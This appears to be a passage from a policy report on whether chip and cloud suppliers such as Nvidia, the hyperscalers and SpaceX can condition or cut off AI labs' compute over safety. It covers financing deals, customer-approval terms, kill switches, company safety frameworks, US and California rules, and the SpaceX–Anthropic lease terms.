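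Rivals have alleged that Nvidia also uses delivery dates to punish customers who deal with its competitors. Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip startup Groq, said many of the customers he met would deny the meeting if Nvidia heard about it. He said they had to pay Nvidia a year in advance and feared their chips would then arrive late. Nvidia said it tried to allocate supply fairly and to help waiting customers find other ways to get compute. Ross was competing for the same customers and offered no proof of a deliberate delay. Groq has since become Nvidia's partner.

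Customers' fear of delayed orders would give Nvidia influence even if it never delayed one for this reason. A cloud company that hides a meeting with Groq would probably also listen if Nvidia asked it not to serve a particular lab.

Nvidia's choices mostly determine which cloud company gets chips, not which lab uses them. Nvidia sold $89 billion in data center products between May and July 2026, and hyperscalers bought $49 billion of that. AWS plans to add two million Nvidia chips by mid-2028 and will decide who rents them. To keep those chips from Anthropic, Nvidia would have to either persuade AWS to accept a restriction on its customers or threaten AWS's deliveries.

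Nvidia told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report described in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the rule applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff had passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

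The US government has been trying to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, so Nvidia probably had political reasons for this rule. The rule would be a poor way to stop a particular lab, because a cloud company could still rent nearly half its capacity to one Chinese developer. But it suggests that Nvidia can influence whom its customers serve without putting anything in writing.

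### Shares, guarantees and backstops

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, almost 12 times as much as in the same period of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). In August, Nvidia put its investments in frontier labs at nearly $50 billion. It also promises to pay some customers' bills if they can't, which helps those customers borrow or sign leases.

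The table lists Nvidia's main arrangements. The guarantee figures come from Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, and the CoreWeave terms come from Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*.

| Company | What Nvidia provides | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30bn for shares, agreed in February 2026, and guarantees of up to $105bn on a campus in Ohio | Pays the rent and uses Nvidia systems there |
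| Anthropic | Up to $10bn for shares, announced in November 2025 | Agreed to buy $30bn of Microsoft capacity running on Nvidia chips |
| An unnamed frontier lab | Credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts | Not disclosed |
| Thinking Machines Lab | An investment of undisclosed size | Deploys at least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems |
| CoreWeave | $2bn for shares, and a $6.3bn backstop until April 2032 | Offers the capacity to its own customers first |
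| Several AI clouds | Guarantees of up to $3.5bn on data center leases | Pay the rent, with Nvidia liable if they default |

The Ohio guarantee is the largest. OpenAI will lease the campus from SB Energy for 20 years, and if it stops paying, Nvidia will cover defined parts of the rent and power bills. In exchange, the first 4.25 gigawatts will house only Nvidia systems, with limited exceptions. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*.

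Nvidia has not described any right to remove OpenAI from the site over safety. It expects that another tenant could take over if OpenAI stopped using the campus, but it said so to reassure investors about a default.

Nvidia has more leverage over the next stage. It can choose whether to support another 3.75 gigawatts at the campus, and it could ask OpenAI to accept safety conditions before agreeing. But it would be negotiating with one of its best customers. With the extension, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments would be worth roughly $600 billion to Nvidia through 2030.

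An earlier plan would have given Nvidia more opportunities to set conditions. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Nvidia could have tried to negotiate a safety test for each stage. The companies never completed that deal, and the 2026 investment replaced it.

Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave could make it slightly easier for CoreWeave to refuse a lab, because Nvidia must pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to anyone else. The agreement is worth $6.3 billion over 79 months, or about $80 million a month if spread evenly. CoreWeave's first OpenAI contract is worth about $198 million a month, so Nvidia's payments could replace at most about 40 percent of that income, and only if the agreement covered the same machines.

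Nvidia has also signed 15-year data center leases that it expects to pass on to other companies, so it will choose who gets some buildings as well as some chips. A lab that can't find a site with enough power might accept conditions from Nvidia that it would reject from a company that only sells chips.

These deals also make Nvidia more dependent on the labs. It expects the labs it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business next year. James Kisner, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, called the company "double exposed", because a downturn would hurt both its chip sales and its investments. Nvidia would also hurt both if it stopped supplying a lab in which it owned shares.

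### The AI Compute Partnership

On July 1, 2026, Nvidia launched a program for smaller cloud companies that could not raise enough money to buy its chips. Lenders usually want such a company to rent its whole data center to one reliable customer for many years. That suits a cloud company serving Microsoft, but not one that wants to serve dozens of startups. Under the program, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* calls the AI Compute Partnership, Nvidia takes on part of the risk:

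1. The cloud company borrows money and buys Nvidia systems.
2. Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else rents it, which guarantees the cloud company a minimum income.
3. The cloud company rents the machines to its own customers.
4. If its income exceeds the minimum, Nvidia gets a share of the excess.

Suppose a data center can earn $100 million a month, and Nvidia guarantees $60 million a month and takes half of anything above that. If the cloud company rents out everything, Nvidia receives $20 million a month on top of what it made from selling the chips. If nobody rents anything, Nvidia pays $60 million a month. These figures are invented because Nvidia has not published its share.

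Nvidia named two Australian companies as early partners. Sharon AI planned to deploy up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus planned a campus in Batam, Indonesia, with up to 170,000. Firmus expected customers to commit $25 billion to $30 billion over the first six years, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026).

By late August, Nvidia had made $36 billion in commitments under the program, nearly six times the CoreWeave backstop but much less than the guarantee for OpenAI's campus. Nvidia stressed that it was not making loans and that independent lenders still judged each project.

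### Nvidia's approval of customers

On August 27, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of these deals the week before. According to Reuters' summary of the article, Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could rent the chips only to customers it approved. It also signaled that they should divide the capacity among several smaller AI companies instead of renting it all to one large customer. Some potential partners objected to this much control.

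Some Nvidia employees also told current and potential customers that the program might attract antitrust scrutiny, partly because Nvidia could dictate so much of how its customers did business. Nvidia had more reason to worry about this than about an ordinary refusal to sell, because it would be restricting another company's sales as well as its own. The Next Web noted at the time that no regulator had opened an inquiry.

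Nvidia replied that its new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware described this as a denial that Nvidia had paused anything. The statement contradicts the idea that Nvidia had abandoned the program but does not rule out a pause in individual deals.

Later evidence suggests the program survived. In September, Nvidia (2026) announced an expansion in Australia that included Firmus and Sharon AI, though it may have used other financing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) still described revenue-sharing agreements as current in October. In November, Kress put Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds at $32 billion, less than the $36 billion reported in August, but the two totals may not count the same agreements.

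It is less clear whether Nvidia still insists on approving customers, or how widely it ever did. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains the backstops and describes the cloud company as free to rent to any other customer. Nvidia may have used different terms in different deals, or dropped the condition when partners complained.

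### How close is this to a veto?

Nvidia has no contract with most of the labs that use its chips. If a startup rents from Sharon AI, for example, Nvidia can't suspend the startup's service or accuse it of a breach. A right to approve customers would let Nvidia forbid Sharon AI to accept the startup in the first place.

Nvidia would also need less evidence than a cloud company that wants to terminate a contract. In the earlier example of a startup training a model on biology research, AWS would have to argue that the training fell under one of its grounds for suspension, or give 30 days' notice. With a broad approval right, Nvidia could withhold approval until the startup had tested its model for dangerous capabilities. Nvidia could apply the same decision to every cloud company in the program, so the startup could not avoid it by moving from Sharon AI to Firmus.

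Refusing a customer would cost Nvidia very little. In the example above, if Nvidia rejected the only company that wanted the data center, it would pay $60 million a month instead of receiving $20 million. Over three months, the difference would be $240 million, or about 0.3 percent of the $77.5 billion operating income that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October. By contrast, a 90-day suspension of one OpenAI contract would cost CoreWeave almost three times its quarterly operating income.

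But the approval right would cover only a small part of the market. The two early partners planned to install up to 210,000 chips between them, about a tenth of what AWS is adding. The largest labs rent mainly from hyperscalers and large neoclouds, which could refuse such a condition. The reports also don't mention a right to withdraw approval later. Without one, Nvidia could keep a lab from starting a training run but could not stop a run by a customer it had already approved.

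The preference for several smaller customers might have had more effect on safety, though only by accident. If Firmus divided its 170,000 chips equally among ten companies, each would need about ten times as long to train a given model as one company using the whole campus. The most compute-intensive models would then be impractical to train there.

Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers*, reported that Nvidia had a commercial motive and wanted to depend less on hyperscalers. Amazon and Google design their own chips, so Nvidia benefits if startups rent from companies that buy only from Nvidia. It also had a financial stake in which customers each cloud company chose, since it would have to pay if those customers left. Nothing in the reports suggests that Nvidia wanted to prevent dangerous training.

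### What Nvidia controls after a sale

Once a cloud company or lab owns its chips, Nvidia can refuse to repair them, provide software or help with problems, but none of these refusals would stop a training run quickly.

If Nvidia refused to replace faulty parts, a lab's cluster would slowly shrink. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a different chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 percent of them. If each had disabled an entire eight-chip server, the loss would have been about 11 percent. Operators keep spare machines to cover such faults, so the run would probably have finished a little late.

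Nvidia could also use its software licenses. Its chips depend on drivers and on CUDA, the software that developers use to program them. In late 2017, Nvidia banned data centers from using its drivers for consumer graphics cards, except for cryptocurrency work. It could in principle write a similar rule against training without safety tests. But a driver already on a machine generally keeps working, so Nvidia would have to sue a customer that ignored the rule.

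Some Nvidia software checks for a valid license. The program that divides one chip among several virtual machines slows down if it can't get a license from a server. A large lab training on bare-metal machines doesn't need that program.

Updates and technical support matter more over time. Without them, a lab would miss security fixes and speed improvements, and it would have to solve hardware problems itself. This would be hardest in the first months of a new chip generation, when few people outside Nvidia know how to make thousands of the chips work together. An experienced lab could still finish a run on a system that was already stable.

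### Kill switches and location checks

A "kill switch" would let Nvidia disable a chip remotely. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them. He argued that hackers or hostile governments could exploit them. Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China, so the company also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers.

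Reber's security argument is serious. Hospitals, banks and power companies use the same chips as AI labs, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the switch could disable all of them. But without a switch, Nvidia can enforce a safety condition only by withholding future help or going to court.

Reber did not object to software that the owner installs and controls, such as a phone's location finder. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software of this kind for data centers. It collects data from the chips, including their location, and sends it to a service that Nvidia hosts.

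One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to respond to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Processing and indirect cable routes add delays, so the chip is usually much closer.

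Members of Congress have proposed requiring location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House. To stop smuggling to China, the bill proposed that advanced chips have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, and that exporters tell the government if they learned that someone had moved or tampered with them. A location check would not help Nvidia stop a dangerous training run in Texas, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

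### Google and Broadcom

Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centers, so it has the leverage of both a cloud company and a chip designer. If it sells TPUs to OpenAI for use in another company's data center, its position will be much closer to Nvidia's.

Broadcom has fewer alternatives than Nvidia if it turns a customer away. It helps Google develop TPUs and is working with OpenAI on a chip of OpenAI's own design. Nvidia can sell the chips it withholds from one lab to almost anyone else, but Broadcom would struggle to find another buyer for a chip made to suit OpenAI. Broadcom could delay OpenAI's next data center by stopping work on the chip, but it would probably lose most of the money from that order.

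## Do cloud companies' safety commitments cover their customers' training?

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia have all published policies on dangerous AI capabilities, but the policies cover only the companies' own models. A lab does not have to meet them to rent a company's chips. The international commitments of 2024 also cover only a company's own models, and Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord of September 2026. Lawmakers and officials have tried to make suppliers check who is training what, but the broadest proposals failed, and the remaining US duties mostly concern foreign customers.

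### Four frameworks for the companies' own models

Amazon's promises in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cover only "frontier models developed by Amazon". The framework sets danger thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could help a non-expert reliably produce and use such a weapon.

Suppose Amazon and Anthropic each train a model on Amazon's Trainium chips, and both models cross the threshold in Amazon's safety framework. The framework requires safeguards before Amazon releases its own model, but it does not apply to Anthropic's model, even though the danger is the same.

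Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers "first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning models that Microsoft makes itself. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. This rule concerns training that Microsoft does, so it would not apply to OpenAI training a model on Microsoft's servers. It also would not normally apply to another company's finished model that Microsoft only hosts for sale.

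Hosted models may come under a broader internal standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's standard as covering the models, platforms and applications "we develop and deploy". Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*, writes that the standard has separate requirements for platform services. The phrase "develop and deploy" is a poor fit for a lab that rents machines to train its own model, because Microsoft neither develops nor deploys that model.

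Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers risks that could stem from "our models" and defines a frontier model partly by comparing it with "other Google models". Google also argues there that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Google Cloud could encourage this by asking the labs that rent its chips to adopt the safeguards, but the framework's stated scope does not include those labs.

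Nvidia's policy has the least bearing on frontier training. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia assesses "our advanced AI models" and says that the company had no frontier models under development. If Nvidia did build one, the model would automatically get the highest of five risk ratings and need approval from an independent committee. This rule applies only to Nvidia's own products, not to the frontier models that other labs train on its chips.

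Some large suppliers may have no frontier AI safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and xAI, but not Oracle or CoreWeave. Those two mainly rent out computers, so they had little reason to write a policy about models of their own.

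### Would these frameworks stop a training run?

Extending the frameworks to customers would not necessarily let suppliers stop a dangerous run. Amazon tests its models during training, but it promises only to withhold a dangerous model from release until it has adequate safeguards, not to stop training it.

Google can also keep developing a model that crosses a threshold for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, as long as it judges that the weights are secure enough against theft. It requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases the model outside the company.

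Microsoft goes further and says it will pause development as well as deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. It runs early tests during and after pre-training, after post-training and before release, so it could discover such a risk while a run was still under way.

These differences would matter if Google cut off Anthropic over a biological danger, as in the earlier example, because Google's best defense would be that it applied the same rule to Gemini. Under its framework, Google could keep training a Gemini model that had crossed the same biological threshold, provided the weights were secure. Google would have a stronger case if it complained that Anthropic had failed to protect its weights, because the framework requires Google to protect its own. Microsoft could defend a demand for a pause more easily than Google could.

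### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nvidia joined later. The signatories promised to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, to set thresholds for intolerable risks and to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them.

The signers also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This is stricter than Amazon's framework, which cites the Seoul commitments but restricts only deployment. But a cloud company that rents chips to a lab is not developing the lab's model in the ordinary sense, so it could keep this promise while a customer trained a model that the company would refuse to train itself.

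The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for a company that ignores them. But a supplier could ask a lab that also signed, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to repeat the promise in their contract so that the supplier could enforce it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up:

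- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for biological, chemical and hacking risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The text places responsibility on the developer. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the line "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which a cloud company could cite as a reason to leave safety to its customers.

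Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote the first draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The Accord set no penalties or timeline.

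Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signers have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the same six companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are again missing, so two of the three hyperscalers have made no promise under the Accord, even about their own models.

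Three of the signers, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia, supply chips to other labs, but the Accord covers them only as developers. Nvidia's auditor, for example, would check the company's controls on its own models. The auditor would have no reason under the Accord to ask which labs Nvidia supplies or what those labs train.

The audits could still help suppliers. A supplier can learn little from its own records about whether a customer's model is dangerous, but an auditor inside the lab may find out. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the lab's own board committee, so the supplier would need the lab's permission to see the reports.

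The table compares all six documents.

| Document | Scope in its own words | Other companies' models | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "frontier models developed by Amazon" | Outside its scope | Tests during training, but only release depends on safeguards |
| Microsoft | "first party frontier model development at Microsoft" | Only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them | Pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |
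| Google | "our models" | Outside its stated scope | Can continue past a misuse threshold if the weights are secure |
| Nvidia | "our advanced AI models" | Outside its stated scope | Committee approval for the riskiest models |
| Seoul commitments | "their frontier AI models and systems" | Outside their scope | No development if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds |
| White House Accord | "its own technology" | Outside its scope | Monitoring, with outside audits |

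### Safety as a condition of renting chips

A supplier could refuse to rent large clusters to labs without good safety practices. The nearest published example is an arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the two companies had together defined capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release.

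Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models before release through a joint safety board. Microsoft had a lot of leverage because it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, but the review came after the main training run was over, and Microsoft did not describe it as a condition of supplying computers. In 2024, the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. A joint review is a weak check on a customer if the supplier is also in a hurry to sell the model.

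AWS's policy of asking about intended uses is narrower still, because it covers only customers of AWS's own AI services. Nvidia reportedly wanted to approve some cloud companies' customers, but for commercial reasons. The hyperscalers' contracts with Anthropic are secret and may include safety conditions. The published CoreWeave contracts, however, show that a large lab can bargain hard for terms in its own favor.

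### Checks on foreign customers

Lawmakers have looked to other industries for ways to make suppliers check their customers. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and banks must keep records and help block illegal payments. Heim and colleagues proposed four similar roles for cloud companies: protecting the computers, keeping records, verifying customers' claims and enforcing the rules by restricting access.

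The US government began with record keeping when the Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify its identity, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same.

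The draft would also have required a cloud company to report within 15 days if it knew a foreign customer was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce planned to define the technical threshold later.

If a Brazilian startup and a Californian startup had each rented the same number of AWS chips to train identical hacking models, the draft rule would have required AWS to report only the Brazilian one. AWS could have kept serving both unless Commerce used another power in the draft to prohibit or restrict certain foreign accounts. The rule might not have covered the Brazilian startup's model if it had been dangerous only in biology.

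In January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI reports. The identity checks rest partly on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and did not revoke. Commerce could therefore revive the checks more easily than the AI reports, which would need a new legal basis or a broad reading of the older order.

Heim and colleagues wanted to also cover domestic customers that use enough compute to train a frontier model. This would close the biggest gap in the draft, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American.

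### California's shutdown clause

California's SB 1047 would have covered American labs. It would mainly have regulated developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, but it also had a section on companies that operate computing clusters. The bill defined a cluster as a set of connected machines with a maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is 100,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, although fewer chips would qualify if their speed were measured at lower precision.

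When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- identify the customer and its business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and check again before each later use on that scale
- keep records of access for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models

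The last duty would have required operators to be able to shut a customer down, but the bill did not say when they must do so, and it did not clearly override a contract that forbade it. CoreWeave can already cut power to OpenAI's servers, but it lacks the contractual right to do so. The assessment duty would probably have changed more, because it would have made operators ask about a training run before it began.

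Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later, he signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which left out SB 1047's duties on cluster operators.

The narrower law may still help suppliers indirectly. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lab that ignored its own promise to pause training might be using its supplier's service illegally. That could give CoreWeave grounds to act against Meta, but would be little help against OpenAI. A lab whose framework restricted only release, however, would not break the law by continuing to train.

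### Export controls

The strictest US duties come from export law. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued guidance on training for customers with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It warned that a cloud company may need a license if it knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance covers two situations:

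- Someone supplies advanced chips to a cloud company, knowing that it will use them to train such a model.
- An American person or company supports the training, for example by renting out the machines.

Export law counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, so a cloud company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. If it discovered such a customer during a run, it would have to stop serving that customer or risk penalties. This is probably the closest US law comes to requiring a supplier to stop a dangerous training run on its own initiative. The requirement would not apply to an American lab whose commercial model could help a terrorist.

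On the same day, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide limits on chip exports. The guidance on training for weapons programs relies on older rules, not on that system.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to allow some sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, case by case. One condition was that buyers have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let Commerce control foreigners' access to chips through the cloud much as it controls exports of the chips themselves. Both measures aim to keep computing power from foreign adversaries, and neither requires a supplier to ask whether an American customer has tested its model.

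### Why leave customers out?

Cloud companies usually divide responsibility with their customers. Under AWS's "shared responsibility model," AWS protects the data centers and the underlying service, and customers are responsible for what they run on it. The division began as a way to assign security work, but it also supports a broader argument that cloud companies should not supervise their customers' research.

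Confidentiality is the most persuasive reason for this. A lab's training data and methods are valuable secrets, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make competing models. If Google asked Anthropic for detailed test results, Anthropic might reasonably worry about who at Google would read them. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by telling Google only whether Anthropic had passed. KYC checks require even less disclosure, because the customer's identity and the number of chips don't reveal how its model works.

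Suppliers can also say that they should be neutral. A lab that builds its business on a cloud service needs to know that the supplier won't cut it off over a disagreement or to help the supplier's own models. But suppliers already refuse some lawful work, such as unapproved cryptocurrency mining. They could protect customers from unfair treatment by applying the same written rule to every training run above a certain size, including their own. Heim and colleagues similarly argued that oversight should cover a company's internal use of its computers, since an AI company could otherwise avoid the rules by not calling itself a customer.

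Lack of expertise is a better excuse for some suppliers than for others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ or hire people who test models for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, while CoreWeave has much less reason to do so. Even an expert would need access to the lab's model, but a supplier could start with simpler questions, such as whether the lab has a safety framework, whether an auditor has checked it and whether the lab has crossed one of its own thresholds. Banks similarly ask where a large deposit came from without investigating the possible crime behind it. A careless lab might still pass such checks if its paperwork is good.

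A promise to check customers also carries legal risk. US courts sometimes hold a company liable for injuries caused by its carelessness in a safety task it took on. A cloud company that promised to screen customers and then missed a dangerous one might be easier to sue than one that had promised nothing. Lawmakers could remove this disincentive by protecting suppliers from such lawsuits if they carried out reasonable checks in good faith.

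A supplier that acts alone may lose business to less demanding rivals. Heim and colleagues raised the same problem for countries, warning that AI development could move to places with weaker oversight. They expected rules to have a limited effect on competition among cloud companies if they covered only the few suppliers and customers involved in very large training runs. That argument supports a legal duty shared by suppliers better than it supports a voluntary promise by one company.

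The frameworks' scope also follows from what governments have asked for. Microsoft wrote its framework because of the Seoul commitments, and revised its scope in February 2026 to match new laws in the EU, California and New York. Those laws regulate companies that develop models. If a new law made suppliers responsible for checking large training runs, Microsoft would probably have to extend its policies to cover its customers too.

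## Has a supplier ever cut off a customer over its conduct?

Nobody has documented a case in which a cloud or chip company stopped, delayed or refused an AI lab's training run over safety. The nearest thing is Elon Musk's statement in May 2026 that SpaceX could take back the computers it rents to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Suppliers have cut off other customers over their conduct, sometimes within about a day, but those customers brought in very little revenue and the evidence against them was already mostly public.

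### Musk's claim

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's company xAI had built it to train its model, Grok. Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

Musk explained on X why he had changed his mind. He said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and was impressed by what they did to make their model, Claude, good for humanity. He wrote that SpaceX would rent computers to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" from Anthropic if its models took "actions that harm humanity".

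The press release did not mention this condition. Roytburg wrote that it was unclear whether the contract included it, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes contract terms from both companies' later filings. Those terms do not include a safety condition, but they are short summaries of long documents.

The contracts are still secret. As SpaceX prepared to go public, SEC staff asked why it had not filed them. SpaceX replied on June 1 that its business did not depend on them, because it could easily find other customers for the chips and because either side could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences". The exit right therefore helped SpaceX avoid publishing the contracts, which would show whether Musk's condition is real.

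Even if the contract repeats Musk's words, they might not cover a training run, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon has not yet engaged in any action. Musk also did not say what counts as harming humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide this himself and called the arrangement a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

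### The disclosed terms

The companies and Musk have described the exit right in four different ways.

| Date | Who described it | Payment | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2026 | SpaceX, in its first public prospectus | $1.25bn a month to May 2029, less in May and June | 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk, on X | Not mentioned | 90 days' notice after a 180-day lease |
| June 12 | SpaceX, in its final prospectus | $1.25bn a month for about 325,000 chips | 90 days' notice after three months |
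| October 26 | Anthropic, in its prospectus | About $3.1bn a month at full delivery, up to $120.5bn in total | 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The May prospectus led to reports of a three-year commitment, such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk objected that SpaceX had not made a multi-year commitment to lease out Colossus, and called the agreement "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Gizmodo. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported him saying that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but might need the chips back if compute became very scarce.

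Musk was probably counting the notice period as part of the 180 days. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which matches the June prospectus and would have allowed an exit in early November 2026. Taken literally, his post describes 180 days plus another 90, which would have put the earliest exit around the end of January 2027.

The October terms replaced all of this. They raised the monthly payment to SpaceX to about two and a half times the June figure and moved the first date for giving notice from August 2026 to January 2027. SpaceX therefore has less freedom to leave this winter than it would have had under the old terms.

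### Why SpaceX hardly needs a safety clause

Suppose SpaceX learns in February 2027 that an Anthropic model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. To use a clause like the one Musk described, SpaceX would have to show that the AI had harmed humanity, which Anthropic could dispute in court. If the first agreement's initial period is over, SpaceX can instead end that agreement with 90 days' notice, without giving a reason.

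A safety clause would still help. It might let SpaceX take back the chips immediately, up to 90 days sooner, and it might apply during the initial periods, when neither side can give notice. A 116-day training run like the one in the earlier example, started on December 5, 2026, would finish on March 31, 2027, a few days before the earliest exit. SpaceX could interrupt that run only if Anthropic broke the contract or if the contract contains something like Musk's condition.

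A supplier that can end a contract without giving a reason can also do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, argued in November that SpaceX could wait for a shortage, end the agreement and offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would lose income if compute became cheap. In July, after someone on X claimed that Musk could cripple Anthropic by withdrawing its computers, Musk wrote "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*.

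If SpaceX did give notice, outsiders might never learn whether it was worried about danger, wanted a higher price or needed the chips for Grok. So although the exit is a powerful tool, other suppliers would not know from its use whether they should worry about Anthropic too.

Anthropic would struggle to replace SpaceX's capacity if SpaceX left in the spring of 2027. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027. Most of that capacity will therefore probably not be running when SpaceX can first leave. Anthropic could try to rent more from Amazon or Google in the meantime, at short-term prices.

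### What Anthropic runs on the chips

When the companies made the deal, Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to run inference for Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic raised customers' usage limits as soon as it had the extra capacity.

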